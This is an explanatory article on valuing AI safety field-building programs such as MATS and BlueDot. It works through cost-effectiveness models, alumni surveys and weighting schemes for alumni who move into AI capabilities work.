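# How to count AI safety program alumni who go on to do AI capabilities work when valuing field-building

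## What field-building programs are valued for, and why some alumni pose a problem

AI safety field-building means recruiting people to work on reducing risks from advanced AI and supporting them once they join. A field-building program can be a course, a fellowship, a student group or a conference. Funders often call this work "capacity-building". The number of people working full time on these risks grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours attributes some of that growth to the surge of interest in AI after large language models appeared, and much of it to programs that sought people out and trained them.

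The programs train people for safety work, meaning research or other work whose main aim is to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced AI. A researcher who tests whether a model deceives its overseers does safety work, and so does a civil servant who drafts rules for companies developing advanced AI.

MATS, a research fellowship that a group of Stanford students started as a part-time project, is a good example of how a program operates. Fellows spend about twelve weeks in Berkeley or London on a research project under an experienced mentor. The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from smaller research groups such as Redwood Research. Admission takes several months. According to MATS, applicants first complete a general form and a short reasoning test, and those on the main technical track then take longer tests of coding and research judgment.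 Mentors interview the applicants who interest them, and a matching procedure combines both sides' rankings. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS pays a stipend of $6,400 a month and covers computing, housing, meals and travel. About three quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months. In the four years to the start of 2026, 446 fellows went through the program. During 2026, MATS moved to three cohorts a year and opened a track for people who want to found organizations or do field-building themselves.

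Fellows pay nothing, so donors have to decide what the programs are worth. In March 2025, the foundation Good Ventures made two grants to MATS, totaling $2.3 million, for the extension projects of a single winter cohort, according to its *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*. It made them on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The aims listed in Coefficient Giving's call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, include supporting people who already do the work, sharing knowledge, and "increasing the number of careers devoted to these problems", which is the easiest of the three to count.

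### Why funders count people

A donor who pays for a fellowship wants to reduce risk, and values additional researchers only as a means to that. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that published cost-effectiveness models of several field-building programs in 2023, considered estimating how much each program lowers the probability of a catastrophe but decided against it. Such estimates would make very different programs comparable, but they require strong assumptions about how a given amount of research changes the final outcome. Evidence on how many people a program reached and what they went on to study is much easier to get, and it arrives early enough for the organizers to make changes for the next cohort.

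Evaluators mostly use a pipeline count, which is the number of a program's alumni who reach a given kind of job, for example "eight of last year's twelve fellows now work in AI safety". MATS gives its count as a percentage at the top of its website, stating that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security".

A head count treats someone who leaves the field after six months the same as someone who stays for twenty years, so evaluators convert heads into years. In the discussion of Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an evaluation of another program for newcomers, the evaluator took a cost of $30,000 per new researcher, assumed that each would do ten years of research (after adjusting for quality and timing), and arrived at 333 research years per million dollars. Assuming five years instead would give 167.

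The worked examples below use the safety-year, which is one year of full-time safety work by a typical researcher. An alumna who spends three years at a safety nonprofit and then leaves for a bank contributes three safety-years. The Center for AI Safety's Quality-Adjusted Research Year (QARY) is a similar unit that also adjusts for role, ability, topic, productivity and timing.

Even a perfect count of safety-years would overstate a program's effect, because some alumni would have done the work anyway. The Center for AI Safety therefore defines a program's benefit as the research expected with the program minus the research expected without it (the counterfactual). If a fellow would have joined the same safety team one year later without MATS, the program added one safety-year, no matter how long the fellow's career lasts.

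80,000 Hours makes a rough version of the adjustment for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time safety jobs. If the courses made each of those 1,000 only about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot would deserve credit for roughly 100 careers. 80,000 Hours concedes in a note that the true figure is more complicated, since some alumni will leave the field and others will join it later. It does not mention that the calculation assigns zero value to the roughly 6,000 people who took a course and do not hold a safety job. If some of them now help make AI systems more powerful, zero may be too high.

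### The money and the survey behind it

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) is the fullest recent statement of the funder's case. Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, whose 11 staff make up a third of the organization's AI grantmakers. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in total that year, so the team accounted for roughly a seventh. The sums may well grow, because Coefficient Giving expects its division for global catastrophic risks, which covers AI and pandemics, to make around $1 billion in grants in 2026.

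Bergal starts from what people in the field call the multiplier effect. Someone who could do safety work can nearly double their lifetime impact by spending a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do it for life. The argument fails if careers are too chaotic to influence deliberately. Bergal's main evidence that they are not is a survey the team ran in 2023. It asked 329 people to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career path, and 60% named at least one program or organization the team was funding. University groups came up most often (25%), then 80,000 Hours (20%) and the effective altruism movement's conferences (12%). MATS, still young at the time, appeared in 2% of answers.

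Bergal acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organizations it was studying. Respondents knew who was asking, which may have brought Coefficient Giving's grantees to mind. The answers also mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, so they are a poor guide to which programs work best now.

The 60% also doesn't measure what programs achieved, because an influence can be important without being decisive, and the figure counts both kinds equally. Julian Hazell, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker whom Bergal quotes, credits a grant and a fellowship with giving him an early start in AI governance, but thinks he would probably have ended up in the field regardless. By contrast, Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organization Apollo Research, told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

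The choice of respondents matters more for this question. The team surveyed people who were already working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Some worked at AI companies, but the team included them because it saw promise in their work. The survey can therefore show how many of the field's successes credit a program, but not what share of a program's alumni became successes or what the others are doing instead.

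### The alumni who go the other way

Some of those others do capabilities work, which mainly makes AI systems more powerful or brings powerful systems sooner. An engineer who finds a way to train the next model at half the cost is doing capabilities work. Much of it takes place at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A safety program might lead some fellows into capabilities work. After three months of running experiments on language models with a mentor from a frontier lab, a fellow has much of what the lab's other teams look for in a new hire, and frontier labs pay far more than safety nonprofits can. But you can't tell which kind of work an alumnus does from the employer's name alone, because frontier labs have safety teams too. Bergal's success stories include Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, and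 Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind.

People in the field disagree about how bad it is to work at a frontier lab. The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* gives a flat "No" to taking such a job, arguing that the labs' primary output is research that hastens superhuman machines nobody is on track to make safe. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* is more divided. It treats such jobs as an important option for people who want to reduce catastrophic risk, but it calls their impact hard to assess, warns of "substantial harm", and says readers should probably avoid particular roles.

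If capabilities work does raise the risk, the multiplier effect applies to it as well. A program would add to the risk by drawing a talented person into AI who then joins a team building larger models.

Funders know that their programs can do harm. Bergal writes in an appendix that a program may misrepresent key ideas to a broad audience, put off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or empower individuals who go on to make the field worse. Bergal counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, among the substantial negatives of past work on catastrophic risks, but thinks the good has probably far outweighed the bad. The appendix doesn't mention capabilities careers by name, though "empowering individuals" may be meant to cover them, and Bergal gives no figure for them.

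One commenter's "big concern" was how far field-building programs create pipelines into capabilities work. The commenter was sure this happened to some extent but did not know how much. Someone replied in the same thread that they expected most programs to add far more to the pool of people working on catastrophic risks than to the speed of AI progress, but also gave no number. Others extended the complaint to the founding of the frontier labs. 80,000 Hours likewise lists steering people into work "with negative impact" among the ways field-building can backfire, and considers such outcomes significantly rarer than good ones. That may be right, but the rarer bad outcomes could still outweigh the good ones if each does much more harm than a good outcome does good.

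### One program, three scores

Suppose a program has nine alumni in AI jobs, eight doing safety work and one doing capabilities work. For simplicity, suppose also that each works for one year and that none would have worked in AI without the program.

An evaluator who counts safety jobs and ignores everything else gives the program a score of 8. One who counts every alumnus "working in AI", or who treats any job at a frontier lab as a success, gives it 9. The remaining possibility is to subtract something for the ninth alumnus, and that requires a capabilities weight, *w*: the harm done by one year of capabilities work, measured in safety-years. The score is then 8 − *w*. This is the program's net value, which in general is

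net value = safety-years added − (*w* × capabilities-years added).

With a *w* of 3, for example, the program is worth 5 safety-years. The other two scores come out of the same formula for particular values of *w*:

| Capabilities weight (*w*) | What the weight implies | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | A capabilities year does as much good as a safety-year | 9 |
| 0 | A capabilities year does neither good nor harm | 8 |
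| 1 | A capabilities year cancels one safety-year | 7 |
| 8 | A capabilities year cancels eight safety-years | 0 |
| 20 | A capabilities year cancels twenty safety-years | −12 |

An evaluator who reports 8 has thus chosen a weight of zero, perhaps without meaning to. The score of 9 rests on a much odder assumption, which few people would defend if asked directly. At a weight of 8, the program breaks even, because the ninth alumnus cancels out the work of the other eight.

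The break-even weight depends heavily on what the alumni would have done without the program. Suppose six of the eight safety alumni would have found equivalent jobs that year anyway. The program then added two safety-years. If the ninth alumnus would otherwise have been writing software for a bank, the program's net value is 2 − *w*, and the break-even weight is now 2. If the ninth already had the lab's offer before the program began, the program added no capabilities work, and its net value is 2 regardless of *w*.

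To choose between these scores, an evaluator has to know both the employer and the role of each alumnus, and what difference the program made to the capabilities alumni as well as the safety alumni. The choice also depends on the size of *w*. In the table, a small *w* slightly lowers the program's score, while a large one lowers it so far that donors should pay to close the program. The sign of *w* is also uncertain. One commenter under Bergal's post thought that capabilities researchers who understand AI safety probably do some good, because they are a little more likely to respond to new evidence and switch. If that good outweighs the harm of their capabilities work, *w* is negative and these alumni raise the program's score.

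## How existing cost-effectiveness models score a capabilities career

The Center for AI Safety's July 2023 models are the natural ones to check for an existing deduction for capabilities alumni, because they cover each participant's whole working life and show how their totals are calculated. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers four programs: the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day program for selected high school students; ML Safety Scholars, a summer course for undergraduates that has since closed; a composite of the safety student groups at top universities; and stipends for undergraduates who do safety research. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers three more, aimed at people who already work in machine learning (ML): a prize competition called the Trojan Detection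 Challenge, and a social and a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading ML conference.

### What goes into a QARY

All seven estimates are in QARYs. One QARY is a year of research by a research scientist of average ability, at the peak of their productivity, working now on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. (Adversarial robustness research tries to keep a model working properly when someone feeds it inputs designed to fool it.) Research that differs from this standard counts for more or less than one. For a single participant, the formula is

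QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt.

The integral adds up the product in the brackets over the 60 years after the program starts. Scientist-equivalence and ability are outside the integral because the formula treats them as constant over a career.

| Factor | What counts as 1 | Other values in the models |
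|---|---|---|
| Labor | 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year | Lower for part-time research |
| Scientist-equivalence | A research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | The average in the ML research community | About 1.5 for PhD students in the student group |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness | Trojans 10, research of limited relevance to safety 0 |
| Productivity | The person's own career peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
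| Time discount | Research done today | 0.8 for research a year from now |
| Staying in AI | Certain to be in the AI profession | Falls over the career |

Several of these numbers are exchange rates between hours of work. A relevance of 10 for trojans research means that the Center for AI Safety would trade ten hours of robustness research for one otherwise similar hour of research on trojans, which are hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model and that a particular input triggers. Similarly, the weight of 10 for professors means that it would trade ten hours of a scientist's time for one hour of a professor's.

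The time discount has the largest effect on the totals. New research topics often grow exponentially, so early work on a topic can shape much of what follows. For this reason, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* discounts the value of research by 20% for each year of delay, which makes research done ten years from now worth about a tenth as much as research done today. According to the write-up, others would set the rate differently because the best safety work may need more advanced models than exist yet.

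The model runs this calculation twice so that it can subtract the research expected without the program. According to *Parameters*, a guide to the model's code, the user enters one set of assumptions for the world with the program and another for the world without it, changing only the values that the program affects. In the guide's example, students' later research has a relevance of 2 with the program and 1 without it, so the program gets credit for the difference.

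A simple example from the student write-up has few enough assumptions to work by hand. A program spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. They graduate in two years and could then do research until year 60, which is 58 years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. With the program, they would work on adversarial robustness (relevance 1). Without it, they would work on something of limited relevance to safety (relevance 0). Every other factor is 1, and there is no time discount. Each student is then worth

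0.02 × 58 × 1 = 1.16 QARYs with the program, and 0.02 × 58 × 0 = 0 without it.

The ten students together add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million. (The match with the 58 years of research is a coincidence.) The 11.6 is an expected value. Ten students, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, produce 0.2 scientists on average, so the program has paid for a fifth of one long research career.

### What the models found

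With the full set of assumptions, the results range from about 5 QARYs per $1 million to 29,000.

| Program | QARYs per $1 million | QARYs added | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | 29,000 | 150 | $5,200 |
| NeurIPS workshop | 3,300 | 360 | $110,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 390 | 26 | $65,000 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 340 | 17 | $50,000 |
| Student group | 140 | 50 | $350,000 |
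| ML Safety Scholars | 19 | 6.4 | $330,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 4.7 | 43 | $9,000,000 |
| *For comparison:* one scientist for a year | 170 | 84 | $500,000 |
| *For comparison:* one PhD student for five years | 35 | 8.7 | $250,000 |

The comparison rows are for paying a talented researcher directly to study trojans. A reader of the student write-up asked how one scientist could produce 84 research years in a single year. One of the model's authors replied that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic with ten times the standard relevance, which makes 100, and that discounting and a little lost productivity reduce this to 84. So a QARY can be much less than a year of a real person's time.

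The figure for the social deserves some skepticism. The $5,200 event gets credit for 150 QARYs because the Center for AI Safety expects it to very slightly shift what attendees study afterwards, and many attendees are professors, who each count ten times. Most of the inputs are guesses, which the Center says its staff mostly arrived at second-hand "following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. It also warns that a program with a low score may still belong in a funder's portfolio.

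If the model counts only costs and the number of students, the undergraduate stipends produce an estimated 560 QARYs per $1 million. Adding realistic chances of becoming a researcher and the weights for different jobs raises the estimate to 2,600, and adding ability and relevance raises it to 18,000. Adjusting for lower productivity early in a career, people leaving AI and the time discount then cuts it to 340.

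Relevance is also the most disputed factor. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* illustrates this with students who all start on research of relevance 0. If a program gives each of them a 10% chance of moving to a topic of relevance 100, their expected relevance rises to 10. A 1% chance of moving to a topic of relevance 1,000 has the same effect. Opinions about which topics matter can differ by factors of this size, and according to the write-up, two plausible views of relevance could lead to estimates of a program's final impact that differ by a factor of 1,000. For the stipends, the estimate could be 340 QARYs per $1 million or 0.34. By contrast, sizeable changes to labor costs, fixed costs or graduates' job prospects changed each student program's result by less than a factor of about three.

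All of this disagreement is about how far above zero a topic's value is. But if some research can be a thousand times as useful as adversarial robustness, there is no obvious reason why the least useful research couldn't be harmful.

### Why capabilities work scores zero

Neither write-up discusses capabilities work as a separate category. The lowest relevance either gives is 0, for research of limited relevance to safety, and this would normally include an alumnus's work on how to train larger models. The alumnus still counts as staying in the AI profession, but the zero for relevance makes their total value zero. The model gives the same value to someone who leaves AI for a bank, because the factor for staying in AI is then zero.

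A relevance score of zero can still lower a program's estimated value. The student model allows for some alumni to leave highly relevant topics after their PhDs, and the program then loses the QARYs they would have produced by staying. A professional program can even get a negative score for an individual. If an ML researcher was doing work of relevance 5 and the program led them into work of relevance 0, the subtraction gives −5 for each year. That deduction counts only the good work the researcher gave up, so it would be the same if they had retired.

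The Trojan Detection Challenge shows how much this can matter when a program changes people only slightly. The Center for AI Safety assumed that, without the competition, half of the entrants' research would be on trojans (relevance 10) and half on topics of relevance 0.1, for an average of 5.05. It left engineers out of this calculation because it did not expect the competition to change what they worked on. It then assumed that the competition moved 2% of the research towards trojans, which raised the average to 5.15. Suppose the competition also moved 1% of the research into capabilities work. If capabilities work has a relevance of 0, the average falls by 0.05 and the program keeps half of its long-term gain. If it has a relevance of −5, the average falls by about 0.1, which cancels the gain.

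The formula also works when relevance is negative. If relevance is the rate at which you would trade one kind of research for another, −1 means you would give up an hour of robustness research to prevent an hour of capabilities work. Relevance can also change over a career, so the model could represent an alumna who spends three years on capabilities work at −1 and then returns to safety at 1. The code is public in the Center for AI Safety's repository *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, where the modelers say they hope other organizations will use or extend it.

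Anyone who deducts for capabilities work should first check what the existing relevance values include, because they often describe the average participant. An average of 2 could mean that everyone works on topics of relevance 2, or that 60% work on topics of relevance 4 and 40% do capabilities work at −1. In the second case, the average already includes the harm, so a further deduction would count it twice. The Center for AI Safety's *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models* lists the definitions and values.

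The relevance figures also need better evidence. For the professional programs, the modelers asked people with experience of each program what they thought participants worked on and how the program had changed it. The Center for AI Safety itself calls this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". It recommends comparing participants' research records before and after a program with those of similar people who did not take part. Those records would also show moves into capabilities work.

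### The simple example with a deduction

In the example of the program with ten students, a tenth of the research it leads to might be capabilities work. If everything else stays the same, including the assumption that the students' research without the program would have been useless but harmless, the safety research now comes to 10.44 QARYs. The evaluator weights the remaining 1.16 units of research by whatever relevance they give to capabilities work.

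| Relevance of capabilities work | Capabilities weight (*w*) | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 11.6 | 58 |
| 0 | 0 | 10.44 | 52.2 |
| −1 | 1 | 9.28 | 46.4 |
| −3 | 3 | 6.96 | 34.8 |
| −9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| −20 | 20 | −12.76 | −63.8 |

At a relevance of 0, the program scores 52.2 per $1 million instead of 58, and the difference of 5.8 is the safety research that was not done. Each step of 1 below zero subtracts another 5.8 for harm. If the true relevance is −1, the model as published would therefore include only half of the loss. At −9, it would include only a tenth, and the program would still score 52.2 despite achieving nothing on balance.

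The break-even weight depends only on the share of the resulting research that is capabilities work. If that share is *c*, then

break-even *w* = (1 − *c*) / *c*.

If 2% of the research is capabilities work, the break-even weight is 49. At 5% it is 19, at 25% it is 3, and at 50% it is 1. For programs with few capabilities alumni, only an evaluator who thinks capabilities work is very harmful will get a negative total. An evaluator who is unsure of *w* can still learn a lot from a good estimate of *c*.

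In this example, a relevance of −1 is the same thing as a *w* of 1, because all of the safety research has a relevance of 1. That will not hold for every program. The capabilities weight measures harm in years of typical safety work, while relevance measures everything against adversarial robustness. If a program's safety alumni mostly study trojans, at relevance 10, then a capabilities year that cancels one of their years has a relevance of −10. An evaluator who entered −1 would be using a *w* of only 0.1. The conversion is

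relevance of capabilities work = −*w* × relevance of the typical safety alumnus's work.

The formula's other factors also multiply the harm, and they may not be suited to measuring it. A scientist with ten times the average ability, like the one in the comparison row, would do about 8.4 QARYs of harm in a year of capabilities work at relevance −1. This seems reasonable, since someone who is very good at research is probably good at capabilities research too. The weight for engineers is more doubtful. At 0.1, an engineer who joins a lab's training team counts as doing a tenth of a scientist's harm, but the Center for AI Safety chose that weight to value safety research, and engineers may matter more in building large models. The time discount has a similar problem. It makes harm ten years away count for about a tenth of harm today, but it is based on the advantages of joining a small safety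 field early, which have no direct bearing on whether capabilities work does more harm in 2027 or 2035. It may be simpler to calculate capabilities years separately, with their own weights for job and timing, and then subtract them.

### How 80,000 Hours scored harmful career changes

For several years, 80,000 Hours measured its success by "plan changes", meaning cases where its advice led someone to a different career. It revised the scoring rules several times, and for a while it subtracted points for bad outcomes.

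80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* gives an early rule, which counted a case if someone reported that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. A reader who joined a team training larger models, believing that this would help the world, would count as one success, the same as a reader who became a safety researcher. In the terms used here, that is a *w* of −1. The organization knew that some of the changes might not be improvements, and left that question to a separate evaluation every year or two.

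80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) rates changes by size, at 0.1, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, and adds up the ratings to get a total for the organization. This separates a small change, such as a pledge to give money to charity, from a successful move into a top-priority career. But the lowest rating is above zero, so an evaluator could leave out a harmful change but not subtract it from the total.

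In its review for 2018, 80,000 Hours began giving negative ratings to cases in which it had "made someone's career worse or they had a negative impact". Staff based each rating on how likely the career change was to have happened anyway, and on how much better or worse the person's impact was than it would have been without 80,000 Hours. A person who would have taken the same capabilities job regardless would get a rating near zero, however harmful the job.

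By then, the organization had recorded 1,986 changes rated 1, 133 rated 10, 20 rated 100 and one rated 1,000, as well as four rated −1 and one rated −10. The five negative ratings took 14 points off a total of about 6,000, or roughly 0.2%. The ratings measure the size of an effect, not the kind of job, so they do not show how many of the five, if any, were capabilities careers.

We can calculate a capabilities weight, *w*, from this scale. A successful move into one of the organization's priority careers, which included technical AI safety research, usually earned at least 10 points. Compared with a safety career rated 10, a capabilities career of the same length would have a *w* of 1 if rated −10, or 0.1 if rated −1.

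The 0.2% is weak evidence that harmful changes are rare. 80,000 Hours said that it had probably missed many of them. It relied heavily on people telling it about their careers, and someone whose career went badly has less reason to get in touch. It also pointed out that new people can set a field back even if each of them looks like a good addition, for example by making it harder to coordinate, and rating individuals would not capture that harm. The total also depends heavily on a few very large successes, so a single very large failure could change it too. One career rated −1,000 would have cancelled about a sixth of all the points recorded since 2011.

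A rating also depends on what the rater thinks of frontier labs. In the same review, 80,000 Hours cited placements at DeepMind as a sign that its job board was working. Someone with a lower opinion of DeepMind might score some of those placements below zero.

The headline figures for 2020 have no negative ratings. *80,000 Hours Annual Review* (Todd, 2021) reports 188 "criteria-based plan changes" and a net 11 new "top plan changes". Staff added twelve top plan changes and removed an old one that, on review, no longer met the criteria. Removing a case changes its score from 1 to 0. If the person had gone into capabilities work and *w* were 1, the score should have been −1 and the net figure 10. The organization's 2026 estimate for BlueDot also has a floor of zero.

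## Finding out where alumni work and sorting their jobs

The break-even formula requires the share of alumni who do capabilities work, and most programs don't publish it. MATS is an exception, but its 2024 survey put the share at 1.4%, while a ratio from its later career data implies about 10%. If every job counts equally and no alumnus would have worked in AI without the program, the break-even weight is 56 using the survey figures and 8 using the later data.

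### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

In early and mid-2024, MATS asked the alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, about their careers. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Of those who replied, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. One person, or 1.4%, chose "working/interning on AI capabilities".

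MATS first published this last figure as 7%, counting five people. It later found that two of the five had not completed the program before winter 2023–24, which put them outside the survey's scope. Two of the other three did not reply until September 2024, too late for the data behind the statistics, which left one person out of 72.

MATS says in its erratum that adding the two late replies would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. It argues that this would be misleading, because several other alumni also replied late and their answers would have to be counted too. MATS is right that you can't add late replies only when they mention capabilities work. But the correction also shows that you can't rely much on the 1.4% figure, since two people are enough to roughly triple it.

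### How much the missing replies could change

About 85 alumni did not reply in time. If none of them did capabilities work, the true share of alumni who did was 1 in 157, or 0.6%. If all of them did, it was 86 in 157, or 55%. The upper figure is implausible, but the survey alone can't rule it out.

| Share of the 85 doing capabilities work | Total doing capabilities work | Share of all 157 alumni |
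|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.6% |
| 1.4%, as among those who replied | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| 5% | 5.3 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 6.1% |
| 25% | 22.3 | 14% |
| All | 86 | 55% |

The two late replies raise the minimum from 0.6% to 1.9%. They don't change the maximum, which already counted both people as capabilities workers.

The share is probably higher among the people who didn't reply because, as with 80,000 Hours' plan changes, someone who has left safety work has less reason to get in touch. Survey researchers sometimes use late replies to estimate what non-respondents are like, and at least two of the late replies here came from people who ticked the capabilities box. If there were 20 late replies, which is a guess, two would be 10% of them, so the 10% row is at least as plausible as the 1.4% row.

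Chance also affects the count. Suppose eight of the 157 alumni (5%) did capabilities work. If MATS had heard from 72 alumni chosen at random, it would still have found one or none of the eight about one time in twenty.

The remedy that takes the least work is to search thoroughly for a random sample of non-respondents. Suppose an evaluator picks 20 of the 85, finds all of them through public profiles, former mentors and a paid questionnaire, and learns that two do capabilities work. Scaling up to all 85 gives 8.5, and adding the one respondent who does capabilities work gives 9.5, or about 6% of all alumni. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 1% to 18%. That is much narrower than 0.6% to 55%, and the search would take perhaps a week's work.

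### Looking alumni up instead of asking them

For *Where do AI safety fellows go* (2025), Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programs, including MATS, GovAI (an AI policy institute) and Tarbell (which trains journalists). Clay used AI tools to extract the information and then judged whether each person worked in AI safety. About 80% did, most of them at nonprofits.

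When a reader asked how many alumni worked at frontier labs and in which roles, Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. Clay made these estimates quickly, without formally defining safety work, and described them as directional.

The 4.5% figure is only a rough measure of the share of alumni who do capabilities work. It may include lab employees who work in policy, security or recruitment, and it leaves out alumni who build more capable systems at startups, universities or smaller AI companies.

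Clay could also see only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, and estimated that they make up a third to a half of all alumni. The dataset has 218 people from MATS, which had 446 alumni by the start of 2026. One commenter suspected that people who had left the field were less likely to mention MATS, because their new employers wouldn't recognize the name. Senior safety researchers might also remove it to avoid unwanted messages, but the commenter thought this less likely. If the missing alumni were twice as likely as the visible ones to hold a non-safety job at a frontier lab, about 7% of all alumni would hold one.

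Anyone combining data from several programs also has to avoid counting people twice. In Clay's data, 139 of the 647 people had done at least one other fellowship. The totals for the nine programs add up to 665, presumably because 18 entries are repeats. A funder who adds up each program's placement figures would count some careers two or three times, including capabilities careers.

### Eight safety jobs for every capabilities job

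The least favorable figure for MATS is a ratio of eight alumni in safety roles to one in capabilities roles, and it seems to come from MATS itself. A commenter, apparently MATS chief executive Ryan Kidd, gave the ratio for "our alumni" in March 2026 in the discussion of Bergal's post, citing "longitudinal MATS career data". The commenter didn't explain how MATS defined the two kinds of role. The ratio may come from research that MATS described after the 2024 survey, when it said it was finding out where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information.

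To turn the ratio into a share, you need to know how many alumni do safety work. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* puts this at about 80% of the 446. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd also gave 80%, but for permanent jobs in AI safety, including independent researchers living on grants. If 80% do safety work, a ratio of 8:1 means that 10% do capabilities work, or about 45 people. Kidd said about 98% of alumni had work of some kind, so the other 8% would have jobs unrelated to either.

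| Data | Alumni covered | Who chose the category | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 | The alumni | 78% | 1.4% | 56:1 |
| Clay, 2025 | 647 from nine programs | Clay, with AI tools | About 80% | 4.5% (non-safety staff at frontier labs) | 18:1 |
| MATS career data, 2026 | MATS alumni | Apparently MATS | About 80% | About 10% (implied) | 8:1 |

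These figures may conflict less than they seem to. Only a third of the people in Clay's dataset went through MATS, and many of the others trained for policy or journalism, where a job on a model-training team is an unlikely next step. Suppose 10% of the 218 MATS alumni in the dataset, or 22 people, had non-safety jobs at frontier labs. The overall share would then be 4.5% if only seven or eight of the other 429 people had such jobs.

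The alumni in the 2024 survey had also had less time to change jobs. Nearly a third of them were doing independent research, which is often temporary and dependent on the next grant. Higher pay at frontier labs gives them a reason to move. Kidd estimated that a junior software engineer at a frontier lab might earn around $350,000, compared with $100,000 to $170,000 for a research scientist at the safety nonprofit FAR.AI.

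A smaller follow-up shows how early results can mislead. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows whose extension ended in July 2024, 18 of whom responded about five months later. Of those 18, 61% were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Three had no job, and one (6%) had a non-safety technical role at a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and had done so, though many had wanted to. Some of them may have joined one since, in safety roles or in others.

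For MATS, 10% is the best starting point. It is more recent than the survey and seems to draw on more complete records, and an organization has little reason to exaggerate a number that makes it look worse. But it comes from a ratio in a comment with no published method, so the range should be wide. An evaluator could also try 5% and 15%, which give ratios of safety to capabilities alumni of 16:1 and about 5:1 if 80% of alumni do safety work. For a policy fellowship, 10% is probably too high.

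### A newer survey that doesn't settle it

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people replied. MATS (2026) included the results in an analysis of how it selects fellows. The breakdown by cohort covers 106 of these people and gives the shares at an "AI safety org" and at a "frontier lab". Across all cohorts, that comes to about 101 people at a safety org and 86 at a frontier lab.

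The two columns add up to far more than 106, so at least 81 people must be in both. The 86 therefore doesn't mean that 81% of alumni do capabilities work. Even as a count of people employed at the labs, 86 is hard to reconcile with Clay's finding that most fellows in safety work are at nonprofits. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and suggests treating the survey as an upper bound on the program's impact. The survey is useful for publications and funding, but it can't be used to estimate the share of alumni doing capabilities work.

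Other programs publish less. LASR Labs, a research program in London, reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a European policy fellowship, reports 70% (58 of 83). BlueDot found that 123 people from its 2022 alignment course, or 37% of the cohort, were later working roughly full time on AI safety. You can't tell from these figures how many of the other alumni do capabilities work. An evaluator who audited 17 programs in 2026 found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their results, so for most of them you can't even calculate bounds like those above.

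Most alumni of a course like BlueDot's are not in safety work. If 37% of the cohort is 123 people, about 210 others took the course. With the same 37% placement rate, the ratio of safety to capabilities alumni would be about 12:1 if 5% of those 210 went into capabilities work (10 or 11 people), and about 3:1 if 20% did.

### A scheme for sorting jobs

Programs sometimes list their alumni's employers but not their roles. MATS's *Summer 2025* page names Anthropic as one of the "alignment organizations" that alumni have joined. GovAI (2025) lists Google DeepMind among its alumni's destinations, alongside the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. Someone who goes from GovAI to DeepMind might write safety policy or help sell products.

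It is better to sort people by what they do. Seven categories cover most cases:

| Category | Typical work | How to count it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work outside the labs | Research at a nonprofit or university, AI policy, field-building | Safety |
| Safety team at a frontier lab | Testing models for deception, interpretability, monitoring | Safety |
| Mixed or dual-use role | Training models to follow instructions, alignment research within a pretraining team | Half safety, half capabilities |
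| Pretraining or product role | Training larger models, making training cheaper, building products | Capabilities |
| Startup selling training environments | Building tasks on which labs train their models | Capabilities, unless the tasks are mainly for safety |
| Unrelated job, study or no job | Banking, a PhD in another subject, looking for work | Neither |
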